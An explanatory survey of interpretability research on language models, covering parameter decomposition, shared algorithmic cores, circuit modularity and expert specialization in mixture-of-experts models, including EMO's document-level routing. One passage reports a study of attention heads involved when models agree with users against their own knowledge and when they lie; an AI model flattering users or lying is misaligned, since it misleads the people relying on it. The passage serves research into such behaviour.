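A mask must keep or remove each weight as a whole, but one weight can serve several functions. The AI company Goodfire has developed a method that divides the weights into overlapping pieces, which Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

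W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity points along v_c and writes that amount along u_c. For example, the identity matrix [1, 0; 0, 1] is the sum of [½, ½; ½, ½] and [½, −½; −½, ½]. When the two inputs are equal, the second piece contributes nothing, so removing it would not change the output.

Many such sums reproduce the same matrix, so the method searches for one in which each token needs few subcomponents. A second network predicts which subcomponents each token needs. Removing any combination of the rest, wholly or partly, must not change the model's predictions much. During training, an adversarial search looks for the removals that change the predictions most, and training then adjusts the subcomponents to reduce that change. Further terms in the loss keep the sum close to the original weights and penalise subcomponents that many tokens need.

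The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. These per-token figures are probably underestimates. When the model ran on only the subcomponents marked as needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer adversarial search could also find harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

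A circuit that seems to explain a prediction can fail the adversarial test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without the adversarial test found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895. Four of them carried the information that a princess is female, and the other two detected "lost" and favoured a pronoun. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could choose which other subcomponents to leave partly active. A search that included the adversarial test kept 150 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared in the circuit for "his" after "The prince lost". Braun and colleagues argue that most searches for subnetworks, including weight masks, probably have the same weakness, because they test only one way of removing the rest of the network.

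The subcomponents often spanned more than one attention head. A single pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of one layer, and removing one member of the pair greatly reduced that attention. This counts against treating heads as the model's natural parts.

Braun and colleagues edited a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction u_c with one that strongly favours the letter "o", which turned emoticons into surprised faces. They also trained small weight changes (LoRA adapters) to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but more across the whole dataset. The result suggests that some functions are separate enough to edit by hand, but Braun and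 colleagues say they deliberately picked a favourable case.

### Cores that different models share

If a circuit is specific to one training run, it may reveal little about other models. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked instead for what independently trained transformers have in common. His method finds directions in a layer's activity that vary a lot between inputs and also strongly affect the output. An algorithmic core is the smallest set of these directions that preserves performance when only the set is kept and brings performance close to chance when it is removed.

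Schiffman first trained three small transformers from different random starts to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol's probability depends only on the previous one. The three networks' weights were almost unrelated. Each network had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional activity, and the cores lay at angles of 75° to 90° to each other, roughly as expected for unrelated subspaces in that many dimensions. But after the best linear matching of coordinates, activity in the cores correlated at about 0.99, and each core reproduced the characteristic rates (eigenvalues) of the process that generated the sequence, so the networks had found the same solution but stored it in different directions.

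He then examined six existing language models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each, a single direction controlled whether the verb agreed in number with its subject. He scored agreement as the chance that a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 means no relation. The score was at least 0.91 when only this direction remained, at most 0.25 when he removed it, and at most 0.10 when he reversed it. Reversing it for "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When he reversed the direction throughout a longer text, GPT-2 medium wrote that "all men is created equal". Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

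In the indirect-object task, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token could produce the answer, but removing it did little harm. To find cores that the models needed, Schiffman had to include the position of the repeated name as well. These cores had 16 to 143 dimensions over the two positions. On new sentences, keeping only these cores gave a score above 0.99, and removing them reduced the score to between 0.53 and 0.69. Tracing individual heads, by contrast, had worked in GPT-2 small and medium but had not carried over to larger models.

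The number of dimensions one has to remove can also grow during training. In networks that learned addition modulo 53, cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions under continued weight decay, while the number sufficient for the task stayed about the same. Weight decay favours copies because it penalises the sum of squares, which is 0.5 for two parts of strength ½ and 1 for a single part of strength 1. An ablation that leaves a function intact may therefore have missed some of the copies.

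### Whether a circuit is a module

Neither of Schiffman's tests requires other abilities to survive the removal of a core. Judging whether circuits are separate requires comparing circuits for different tasks. Hanna and colleagues did this for five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five about its use, such as naming a country's capital. The median overlap in edges between two circuits was 0.11. Two random sets, each containing 2% of the edges, would overlap by about 0.01, so the circuits share far more edges than expected by chance, though the overlap is still small. Circuits for two tasks about form overlapped only slightly more, at 0.15, so there was no sign of a shared grammar module.

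Overlap in edges does not measure how important the shared edges are. Another test keeps only the circuit for one task and checks whether it can perform a different task. With this test, Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division between form and use, since circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports a similar division between language and arithmetic in five models. The models used similar circuits for sums written in digits and in words, but a different one for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it. Even the circuits for parsing a sentence and for deciding which part of a sum to calculate first could not perform each other's task. But Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared edges may account for much of the circuits' performance,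 so low overlap does not establish independence. A circuit that cannot perform another task might still contain something the other task needs.

Li and Subramani ran the more relevant test. In five models, they removed each circuit and measured the damage to six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The average overlap between these circuits was 0.56, much higher than Hanna and colleagues' figure, partly because two tasks can use the same component through different edges. With the other discovery method, the difference in accuracy loss was 5.4 points. Most of these circuits are therefore not functional modules.

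Circuits made of individual neurons did better, with a difference of 29.4 points, but each example of a task used mostly different neurons. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. Features extracted from one model's activity gave similar results to neurons. Addition came closest to having a module made of whole components. Removing the components in its circuit that were not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

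In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them multilayer perceptrons. Li and Subramani suggest that these do general work, such as converting tokens into a useful form. The strongest parts of a circuit may be more task-specific. In *K-MSHC* (2025), grammar and arithmetic shared about 20% of their attention heads when weaker heads were included, but very few of their strongest heads. Even a component that belongs to only one circuit reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so removing it can change the input to every later component. Training with a clusterability penalty made circuits smaller, but a small circuit can still depend on the residual stream.

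A circuit also describes one behaviour, usually on one type of sentence, whereas a value fragment should influence many choices. Such a fragment would more likely be a part shared by the circuits for all behaviours involving one concern and absent from other circuits. Overlap between circuits could therefore be evidence for one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found attention heads that were important both when models agreed with users against their own knowledge and when they lied. In the largest models, these heads were sufficient but not uniquely necessary, so other parts could apparently perform the same function. The heads might also only detect that a statement is false, without making the model more or less likely to say it.

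## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize in

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has separate parts from the start, whereas a dense network has them only if training produces them. No weight connects one expert in a layer directly to another, so the experts are structural modules. Whether they are also functional modules depends on which tokens the router sends them and what they do with those tokens. Researchers disagree about whether they are, partly because some study whole experts and others study neurons or groups of experts.

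### How the router chooses

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard procedure. The router is a matrix P that turns a token's activity vector h into one score per expert, s = Ph. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Only the k experts with the highest values process the token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

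y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run. Many models then rescale these two experts' values to add to 1, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Others use 0.64 and 0.24 as they are.

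The router makes this choice separately for each token at each layer, so it never sends a whole question to one "maths expert". Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of the studies below examined, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per layer. One token therefore passes through 384 experts, and the next token may pass through a largely different set. Expert 50 in layer 30 has no special relation to expert 50 in layer 31.

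Without some correction, training tends to favour a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, use a simplified version:

L = ‖ (1/N) Σₜ softmax(Phₜ) − 1/E ‖²

The loss averages the router's probabilities over N tokens and penalises any difference from an equal share, 1/E for each of E experts. If every token had the scores in the example, the averages would be 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 instead of 0.25 each, and the loss would be 0.23. Suppose instead that the tokens fall into four equal groups, with the same four scores rotated so that each expert scores 2 on a different group. Every average is 0.25 and the loss is zero, although the probabilities for each token are as uneven as before. The loss thus forces different tokens to use different experts, but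 it does not determine which tokens go to the same expert.

What experts specialize in also depends on the size of the sample over which training balances the load. If a small batch contains only recipes, the loss pushes the router to spread recipes over all the experts. Lasy and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for experts to specialize in a single subject. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models balanced over small batches used the same experts regardless of topic.

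### Domains or tokens

The first reports on open MoE models mostly counted how often the router picked each expert on text from different sources. As Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) recount in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the developers of OLMoE and the DeepSeek models reported experts that favoured broad domains such as code or biology. Work on OpenMoE and Mixtral suggested instead that experts specialize in individual tokens and syntax. Mixtral's developers saw no obvious pattern in which experts the router picked for different topics, and the OpenMoE study found that an expert's preference for a token hardly depended on context.

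Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts specialised little because its developers created them by "upcycling", which starts all the experts from the weights of an existing dense model. They attribute the OpenMoE result to too little training. They also gave gpt-oss-20b, a later open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The two occurrences shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers.

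Counting also has weaknesses. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, point out that the researcher chooses the categories in advance and that they are usually coarse. The label also applies to a whole document, while the router decides token by token, so the ordinary narrative in a maths problem about a shopping trip is labelled as maths. Counting also includes selected experts that may contribute almost nothing to the layer's output.

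### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the router is linear. A token's hidden state h is its activity vector at the point where the router reads it. Their first proposition bounds how far apart the scores of two tokens can be:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The matrix Π keeps only the main directions, those along which hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. When the main directions hold nearly all the variation, the last term is close to zero, so two tokens whose hidden states are close along those directions must receive similar scores.

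Distant hidden states can also receive similar scores. If the router uses only the first of two coordinates, the states (1, 0) and (1, 5) get identical scores. Wang and colleagues tested five models on pairs of tokens from web text and found that in all five, close pairs always had similar scores, while distant pairs could have similar or different ones. The proposition covers the scores but not the final selection of experts, so two nearly identical tokens can still go to different experts when two experts' scores are almost tied.

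This is a weaker argument against domain experts than the paper's title suggests. Training shapes the hidden states as well as the router. If it moves the hidden states for code and medical text into different regions, a linear router can separate them. Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of a web passage and a mathematics passage tended to be less similar than those of two passages from the same source, and that less similar passages tended to use less similar experts. They accept that this explains earlier reports of domain preferences.

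Their second proposition concerns load balancing. Each hidden state is a sum μ + ξ, where μ is the same for all tokens and ξ differs. If μ scores higher for some experts than others, it pushes every token toward those experts. To keep the load even, the router must give μ the same score for every expert. This adds a constant to all of a token's scores, which leaves the softmax unchanged (5, 4, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 and −1), so a balanced router ignores what its tokens have in common.

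The proof assumes small scores. The router suppressed the shared direction in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one. However, the two models were also trained with different optimisers, and hidden states in Trinity-Mini did not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

Specialization is less orderly below the level of broad domains. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics contest, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. They then measured the overlap between these sets in the same way as for circuits. Two sets of 40 experts that share 30 contain 50 distinct experts, so their overlap is 30/50, or 60%.

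Routing overlapped by about 60% between different writers' solutions to the same problem. It overlapped at least as much between one writer's solutions to different problems, and much more between one writer's repeated solutions to the same problem. The writer's manner seems to affect routing at least as much as the problem does, which is evidence against experts specializing in particular kinds of problem. The comparison provides little evidence about broad domains, because every text was a solution to a math contest problem.

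Routing can also change once a model starts to write. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts, but the patterns diverged as the model generated its answer to the question. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included answers. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, another MoE model, and suspect that the effect in gpt-oss comes from the fixed format in which it begins its answers. Researchers looking for an expert that influences a model's choices therefore need to record which experts the model uses while it chooses, as well as while it reads the question.

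### One job per expert, or several

Herbst and colleagues disagree with both older camps. In their account, experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

The study first compared neurons in 12 models on 58 simple concepts, including "verb", "function call" and "numerator of a fraction". For each concept, a probe could read only the k most informative neurons of an expert or, in a dense model, of a layer's multilayer perceptron. Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while probes on dense models needed more. Probes also did better on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, than on the dense OLMo-7B. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

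Two features of the method favour the MoE models. Herbst and colleagues used the best-performing component for each concept, and an MoE model has far more components to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which can make a concept too easy to detect. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. If 95% of an expert's tokens are verbs, a probe that always answers "verb" scores 0.97.

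To describe whole experts, they collected the passages in which each expert changed the residual stream most. A language model read 20 of these passages and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. The model then had to use that description to tell ten more of the expert's passages from ten belonging to other experts. In the OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3 layers they examined, most descriptions scored above 0.8. One expert continued the names of Iranian administrative districts, and another completed the rules of role-playing games.

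They also tested whether experts promoted the words expected from their descriptions. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote prompts with a trigger word and a target word. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target in its layer or among the top eight. Only eight experts in a layer run on each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. On prompts written for other experts, the expert stayed inactive 80% of the time, but an average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens. The cases in which the expert ranked first are better evidence that it promotes the expected words.

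Herbst and colleagues also compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and scored the difference from 0 to 1. The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. They take such increases as evidence that experts have narrow tasks. However, dividing the vocabulary more finely nearly always reveals more unevenness, so some increase was bound to occur, and a small one is not informative. A large increase is still evidence of a narrow task, because an expert that promoted all biological terms in their usual proportions would score about the same at every level of detail.

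Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert covers several unrelated subjects. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild an activity vector from a few features out of a large dictionary. Real text contains many more micro-domains, or narrow topics, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to serve many of them. Whereas an expert that specialised in a domain would serve related micro-domains, one with "superposed specialisation" would serve unrelated ones, which would interfere little with each other because they rarely occur together.

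For each expert, researchers took the 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that best predicted when the expert would be selected. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for 20 features placed at random. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and spices.

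Lasy and colleagues compare these averages with the single cluster that a pure domain expert would occupy. This standard seems too strict, since a medical expert's features for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration could easily fall into several of the 50 clusters. The results do show that experts each cover far more than one narrow topic, and that an expert's topics are somewhat more related than they would be by chance.

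Lasy and colleagues also retested the descriptions that Herbst and colleagues' method produces. The average F1 was only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for descriptions that combined many SAE features. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 0.8 because the tests differed in difficulty. Answering "yes" every time scores 0.67 on the earlier test's ten positive and ten negative examples, but 0.26 on Lasy and colleagues' 15 positives and 85 negatives. The earlier test also drew its positives from the passages where the expert had the most effect, while the later one drew them from any passage in which the router selected the expert. An expert can have one clear job in the passages where it has the most effect and a mixture of minor ones elsewhere. The two groups still disagree about whether one short description can explain an expert's routing, and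 the retest favours Lasy and colleagues on that point. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the earlier method's descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

Zhuo and colleagues measured what experts contribute instead of when the router selects them. The output of an MoE layer is a weighted sum, so the strength of any SAE feature computed from it divides exactly among the experts:

f = Σⱼ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b

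Here uⱼ is expert j's output, w is the direction the feature reads, and b is a constant. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest router weight averaged 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied an average of 51% of the positive contributions. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share is at least 20%. About 62% of the roughly one million features had exactly one dominant expert.

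Some experts had clear themes. Of the features that expert 50 dominated, 87% concerned Java development, compared with 2% of a sample of features from the other experts. The figures were 79% and 3.5% for an expert on web pages, and 78% and 2% for one on geometry. Expert 72, however, combined algorithms with exercise and health, as Lasy and colleagues would predict. A language model grouped all 128 experts by theme, and assigned 28 to computing, 20 to mathematics and reasoning, and 36 to punctuation, document layout, languages, names and similar matters. One layer therefore contains both experts for subjects and experts for the form of a text.

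These experts look more coherent than those in *RouterInterp*, and the difference in method may explain why. The router could send the Java expert many tokens on which the expert has little effect. Qwen3 also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each expert has fewer topics to cover. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same model, so the effect of the method is untested.

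### Experts that serve every domain

Specialised experts might still contribute little to a model's output. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B rely on a "standing committee" of experts that recurs across domains. On the paper's overlap measure, the sets of experts for different domains scored about 0.87 in each model. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert receives it all, was between 0.90 and 0.95.

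Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also found that general experts accounted for most activations in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. They tested the models on recognising emotions in television dialogue, general-knowledge questions and mathematical word problems. They call an expert a domain expert if the router selects it often and confidently in one of these areas, and a driver expert if it has a large causal effect, though an expert can be both. They estimated this effect by disturbing the router's scores and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The share of tokens that went to driver experts peaked near the middle layers.

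They then turned chosen experts up or down by multiplying their scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. In the example with four experts, changing the first score from 2 to 2.4 raises that expert's weight from 0.73 to 0.80, and changing it to 1.6 lowers the weight to 0.65. On emotion recognition, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.556 with the domain experts turned down and to 0.515 with the driver experts turned down. Driver experts also mattered more in Qwen-MoE. But in Mixtral, accuracy fell slightly further with the domain experts turned down (from 0.514 to 0.431) than with the drivers turned down (to 0.441). Turning experts up improved accuracy by an average of 2.08% for domain experts and 3.00% for drivers.

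An expert, like a cluster of neurons, can have a large effect on predictions without being a functional module, because every task may depend on it.

Hu and colleagues also call Mixtral the most specialised of the three models, which contradicts the older reports. Their evidence is weak. They score an expert in each domain as A(1 − H), where A is how often the router selects it and H is the router's uncertainty. A high score should indicate a domain expert, but they treat Mixtral's conspicuously low scores as evidence of specialisation. The scores are also hard to compare between models, because the average expert receives 25% of tokens in Mixtral and about 9% in DeepSeek-MoE.

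### Domain neurons spread over mixed experts

An expert contains hundreds of neurons or more, and different domains may use different ones. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every expert neuron in six models by its contribution to the layer's output:

I = √( Σₜ (pₜ aₜ)² ) · ‖w‖

For each token t, pₜ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert and aₜ is the neuron's activity. The vector w holds the neuron's outgoing weights. The researchers calculated the scores for nine kinds of text: code, and two forms each (ordinary text and multiple-choice questions) of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each kind, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

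The table's first two columns of numbers show how much these sets overlap between two samples of the same kind of text and between samples of different kinds. Unrelated sets would overlap by about 6%. The last two columns are about whole experts.

| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Correlation with routing | Extra share of own domain's routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 0.67 | 26 points |
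| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 0.57 | 19 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 0.57 | 21 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 0.65 | 20 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 0.37 | 4 points |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 0.64 | 14 points |

Zhou and colleagues linked neurons to experts by taking the neurons selected for only one domain and measuring which experts had a disproportionate share of them. If code accounts for 10% of all such neurons but 30% of those in one expert, that expert is enriched for code by a factor of 3. Enrichment correlated with how strongly the router preferred the expert for that domain on new text, though the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38 when they corrected for how many tokens each expert receives. As a group, the experts clearly enriched for a domain also received a larger share of that domain's routing than of other domains'. The last column gives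 the difference in percentage points.

This makes several of the other findings compatible. A domain can have its own neurons without having its own expert, because those neurons are spread over experts that also serve other domains. Lasy and colleagues would see those experts as mixtures, while a count of router choices would show mild preferences for certain domains. Domains also use partly different neurons within the experts they share. The overlap across domains in Qwen3 was 16%, but it could have reached 29% if routing were all that distinguished domains, since each expert would then rank its neurons in the same order for every domain.

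Some of the apparent difference between domains is a difference in vocabulary. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample of text, the overlap across domains rose, in OLMoE from 24% to 48%. But between 74% and 91% of the gap between the two kinds of overlap remained. The same word engages different neurons in a medical text and in a program, which token identity alone cannot explain.

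The standing committee is harder to reconcile with these results. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 16% of experts enriched for a domain received on average 40% of the routing for that domain and 14% of the routing for others. Yet *The Illusion of Specialization* reports a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 for how concentrated the same model's routing is. Sending every token to the same eight of 128 experts with equal weights would give 0.94. Zhuo and colleagues found that each of the 128 experts dominated at least some features in all three layers they studied. Wang and colleagues note that the committee study used short benchmark questions, whose shared format may have activated the same experts. Zhou and colleagues found that the experts used for ordinary text and for multiple-choice questions from the same domain overlapped by only 35% on average. The effect of format could explain some of the shared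 routing, though probably not such extreme concentration. For this model, the evidence for some division by domain is stronger than the evidence for a standing committee, because two different methods support it.

Ablation shows that the models depend on their domain neurons. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for code, all six models failed nearly every problem in two programming tests. Removing the top neurons for mathematics reduced accuracy on a set of school problems from as high as 97% to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test.

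But they tested each ablation only on tasks from the matching domain, so the results don't show whether a model without its code neurons could still do mathematics, as a double dissociation would require. The ablations probably hurt performance in other domains too, because the ablated sets included neurons that those domains also use. In the smaller sets used for the table, only 28% to 40% of a domain's neurons belonged to that domain alone.

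Zhou and colleagues also tracked how important each neuron was during training. In pre-training, the ranking of neurons kept changing even when the ranking of whole experts was nearly stable. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the neuron ranking again, and the correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. Later stages, including training on human preferences, left the ranking almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99. If preference training gives a model new values, it apparently does so without changing which expert neurons matter most for ordinary text. It could still change what those neurons do, or act through attention, which the ranking doesn't cover.

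## Training mixture-of-experts models whose parts work alone

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are separate components, but someone who needs only the model's mathematical ability usually can't delete the experts that seem unrelated to mathematics without harming that ability. In this section, a module is a group of experts that keeps one ability when all the other experts are removed. Several research teams have changed how they train MoE models to produce such groups. The most thorough test so far is of a model called EMO.

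### Why separate experts are not enough

A whole text uses far more experts than a single token. If each token picked eight of 128 experts at random, 36 tokens would use about 90% of a layer's experts. Real choices are less scattered, but texts on every subject need the experts that handle punctuation or prepositions. Lasy and colleagues sorted text into 16 sources, including code, legal documents and web pages, and found that routing mostly varied little between them, although some experts strongly favoured one source.

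Even strongly uneven routing would not prove that a group of experts can work alone. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and uses eight for each token, and 32 of the experts receive 80% of the routing on mathematics. If the other 96 are removed, a mathematics token loses on average 1.6 of its eight experts, and the router replaces them with experts it had ranked lower. This happens in every layer, and the errors accumulate. Removing the other experts tests whether the remaining 32 contain everything the task needs, which counting the router's choices cannot show.

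Routing counts also poorly predict what happens when a group of experts is switched off. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) used routing to pick 16 experts per layer for each of six areas in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. They fixed their predictions before switching off one group at a time. A group passed if switching it off did more damage in its own area than switching off 16 random experts, and at most a third as much damage in any comparable area.

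Allowing for sampling error, only the Arabic group passed. Removing it raised the model's loss by 1.80 on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on any other language. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss by 1.29 on Spanish and by 0.43 on Arabic, almost exactly a third as much. The groups for mathematics, code, Chinese and general knowledge also failed. Even heavily used experts were not indispensable, since switching off up to 32 of the experts that all areas shared most lowered the score on a broad exam by only about 11 points. These results come from one model, and some of the accuracy tests had as few as 25 questions, but they give little reason to expect standard training to produce usable modules.

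### One pool of experts per document

EMO's training method (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject. All the tokens in a document must be routed to experts from a shared pool, and different documents can have different pools. Nobody labels the documents or assigns subjects to experts.

In each layer, the router first calculates its usual probabilities pₜ for every token t, and averages them over the document's T tokens:

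p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest averages. The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), for i in D and summing over all j in D

Each token uses the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities.

In a layer with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token, the router might give a document's three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5). The averages are about 0.23, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.27, so the pool contains experts 2 and 4. An ordinary router would send the first token to expert 1, but here it goes to expert 2, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Expert 2 therefore learns from a token it would not otherwise have received. In the same way, a group of experts that often serves medical documents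 has to learn to process everything in them, including punctuation.

In shorter training runs, varying the pool size worked better than fixing it at 32 experts. With the fixed size, the model scored 29.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when it kept eight experts per layer, 36.6% with 32 and, oddly, 33.6% with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the pool size, d, at random for each document, from eight up to the full number of experts that the router can choose. The scores rose to 33.7%, 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively. With this rule the average pool holds about half the experts, so many documents face only a loose restriction.

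Load balancing over small batches pushes each document's tokens to spread over all the experts, which conflicts with keeping them within a pool. Wang and colleagues instead balanced expert use across all the documents that many processors were handling at once. Medical and legal documents can then use different experts while the overall load stays even. Training was unstable with the usual local balancing.

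### How well the subsets work

The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 128 experts, eight of which are active for each token. One of the 128 is a shared expert that processes every token and stays outside the pools. Wang and colleagues trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. As a controlled comparison, they also trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

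With all experts available, EMO scored close to the standard model but slightly worse on four of five measures. It averaged 63.1 against the standard model's 63.9 over nine multiple-choice tests, and 57.9 against 59.7 over five tests of written answers. It scored 18.5% against 19.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 12.0% against 13.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It did better only on MMLU itself, by 42.8% to 42.4%. Wang and colleagues call this matching performance, which is fair for most of the measures, though EMO's GSM8K score is about a seventh lower than the standard model's.

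To test subsets of experts, they sorted the exam questions into subject areas such as physics, law and history. For each area, they averaged the router's probabilities over a set of sample questions, kept the experts with the highest averages in every layer and deleted the others. The first three columns of scores below are for EMO, and the last is for a standard MoE that switched to document pools only for the final 50 billion tokens of training.

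| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, pools added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% | 32.1% |

EMO lost about 1 percentage point when it kept only 25% of its experts, and about 3 when it kept 12.5%. The standard MoE lost about 10 and 15 points. In one example, both models had eight experts per layer and were asked how much longer one boy slept than another. The standard model repeated "2005" over and over, while EMO reached the right answer.

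Small drops matter more than usual because the full model is weak. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the full EMO is only about 18 points above chance, and the 16-expert subsets lose about a sixth of that margin. It is unknown whether a much stronger model could be cut down with as little loss in score.

The choice of experts clearly mattered, since randomly chosen subsets soon fell to the level of guessing as they shrank. A single sample question, preceded by a few worked examples, was enough to choose a subset that performed about as well as one chosen with the full set of questions. Wang and colleagues also tried the selection method from *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), which uses both how much each expert contributes to the residual stream and how often the router picks it. This method made little difference to EMO. It helped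 the standard model when many experts remained, but performance still collapsed with small subsets.

The averages leave out the exams' catch-all category, "other", which has no single subject. In the shorter training runs, EMO subsets of 32 and eight experts did worse in that category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but matched or beat them in the rest. We would expect this if the abilities are in different experts, but it limits the 1- and 3-point figures to tasks with a recognisable subject.

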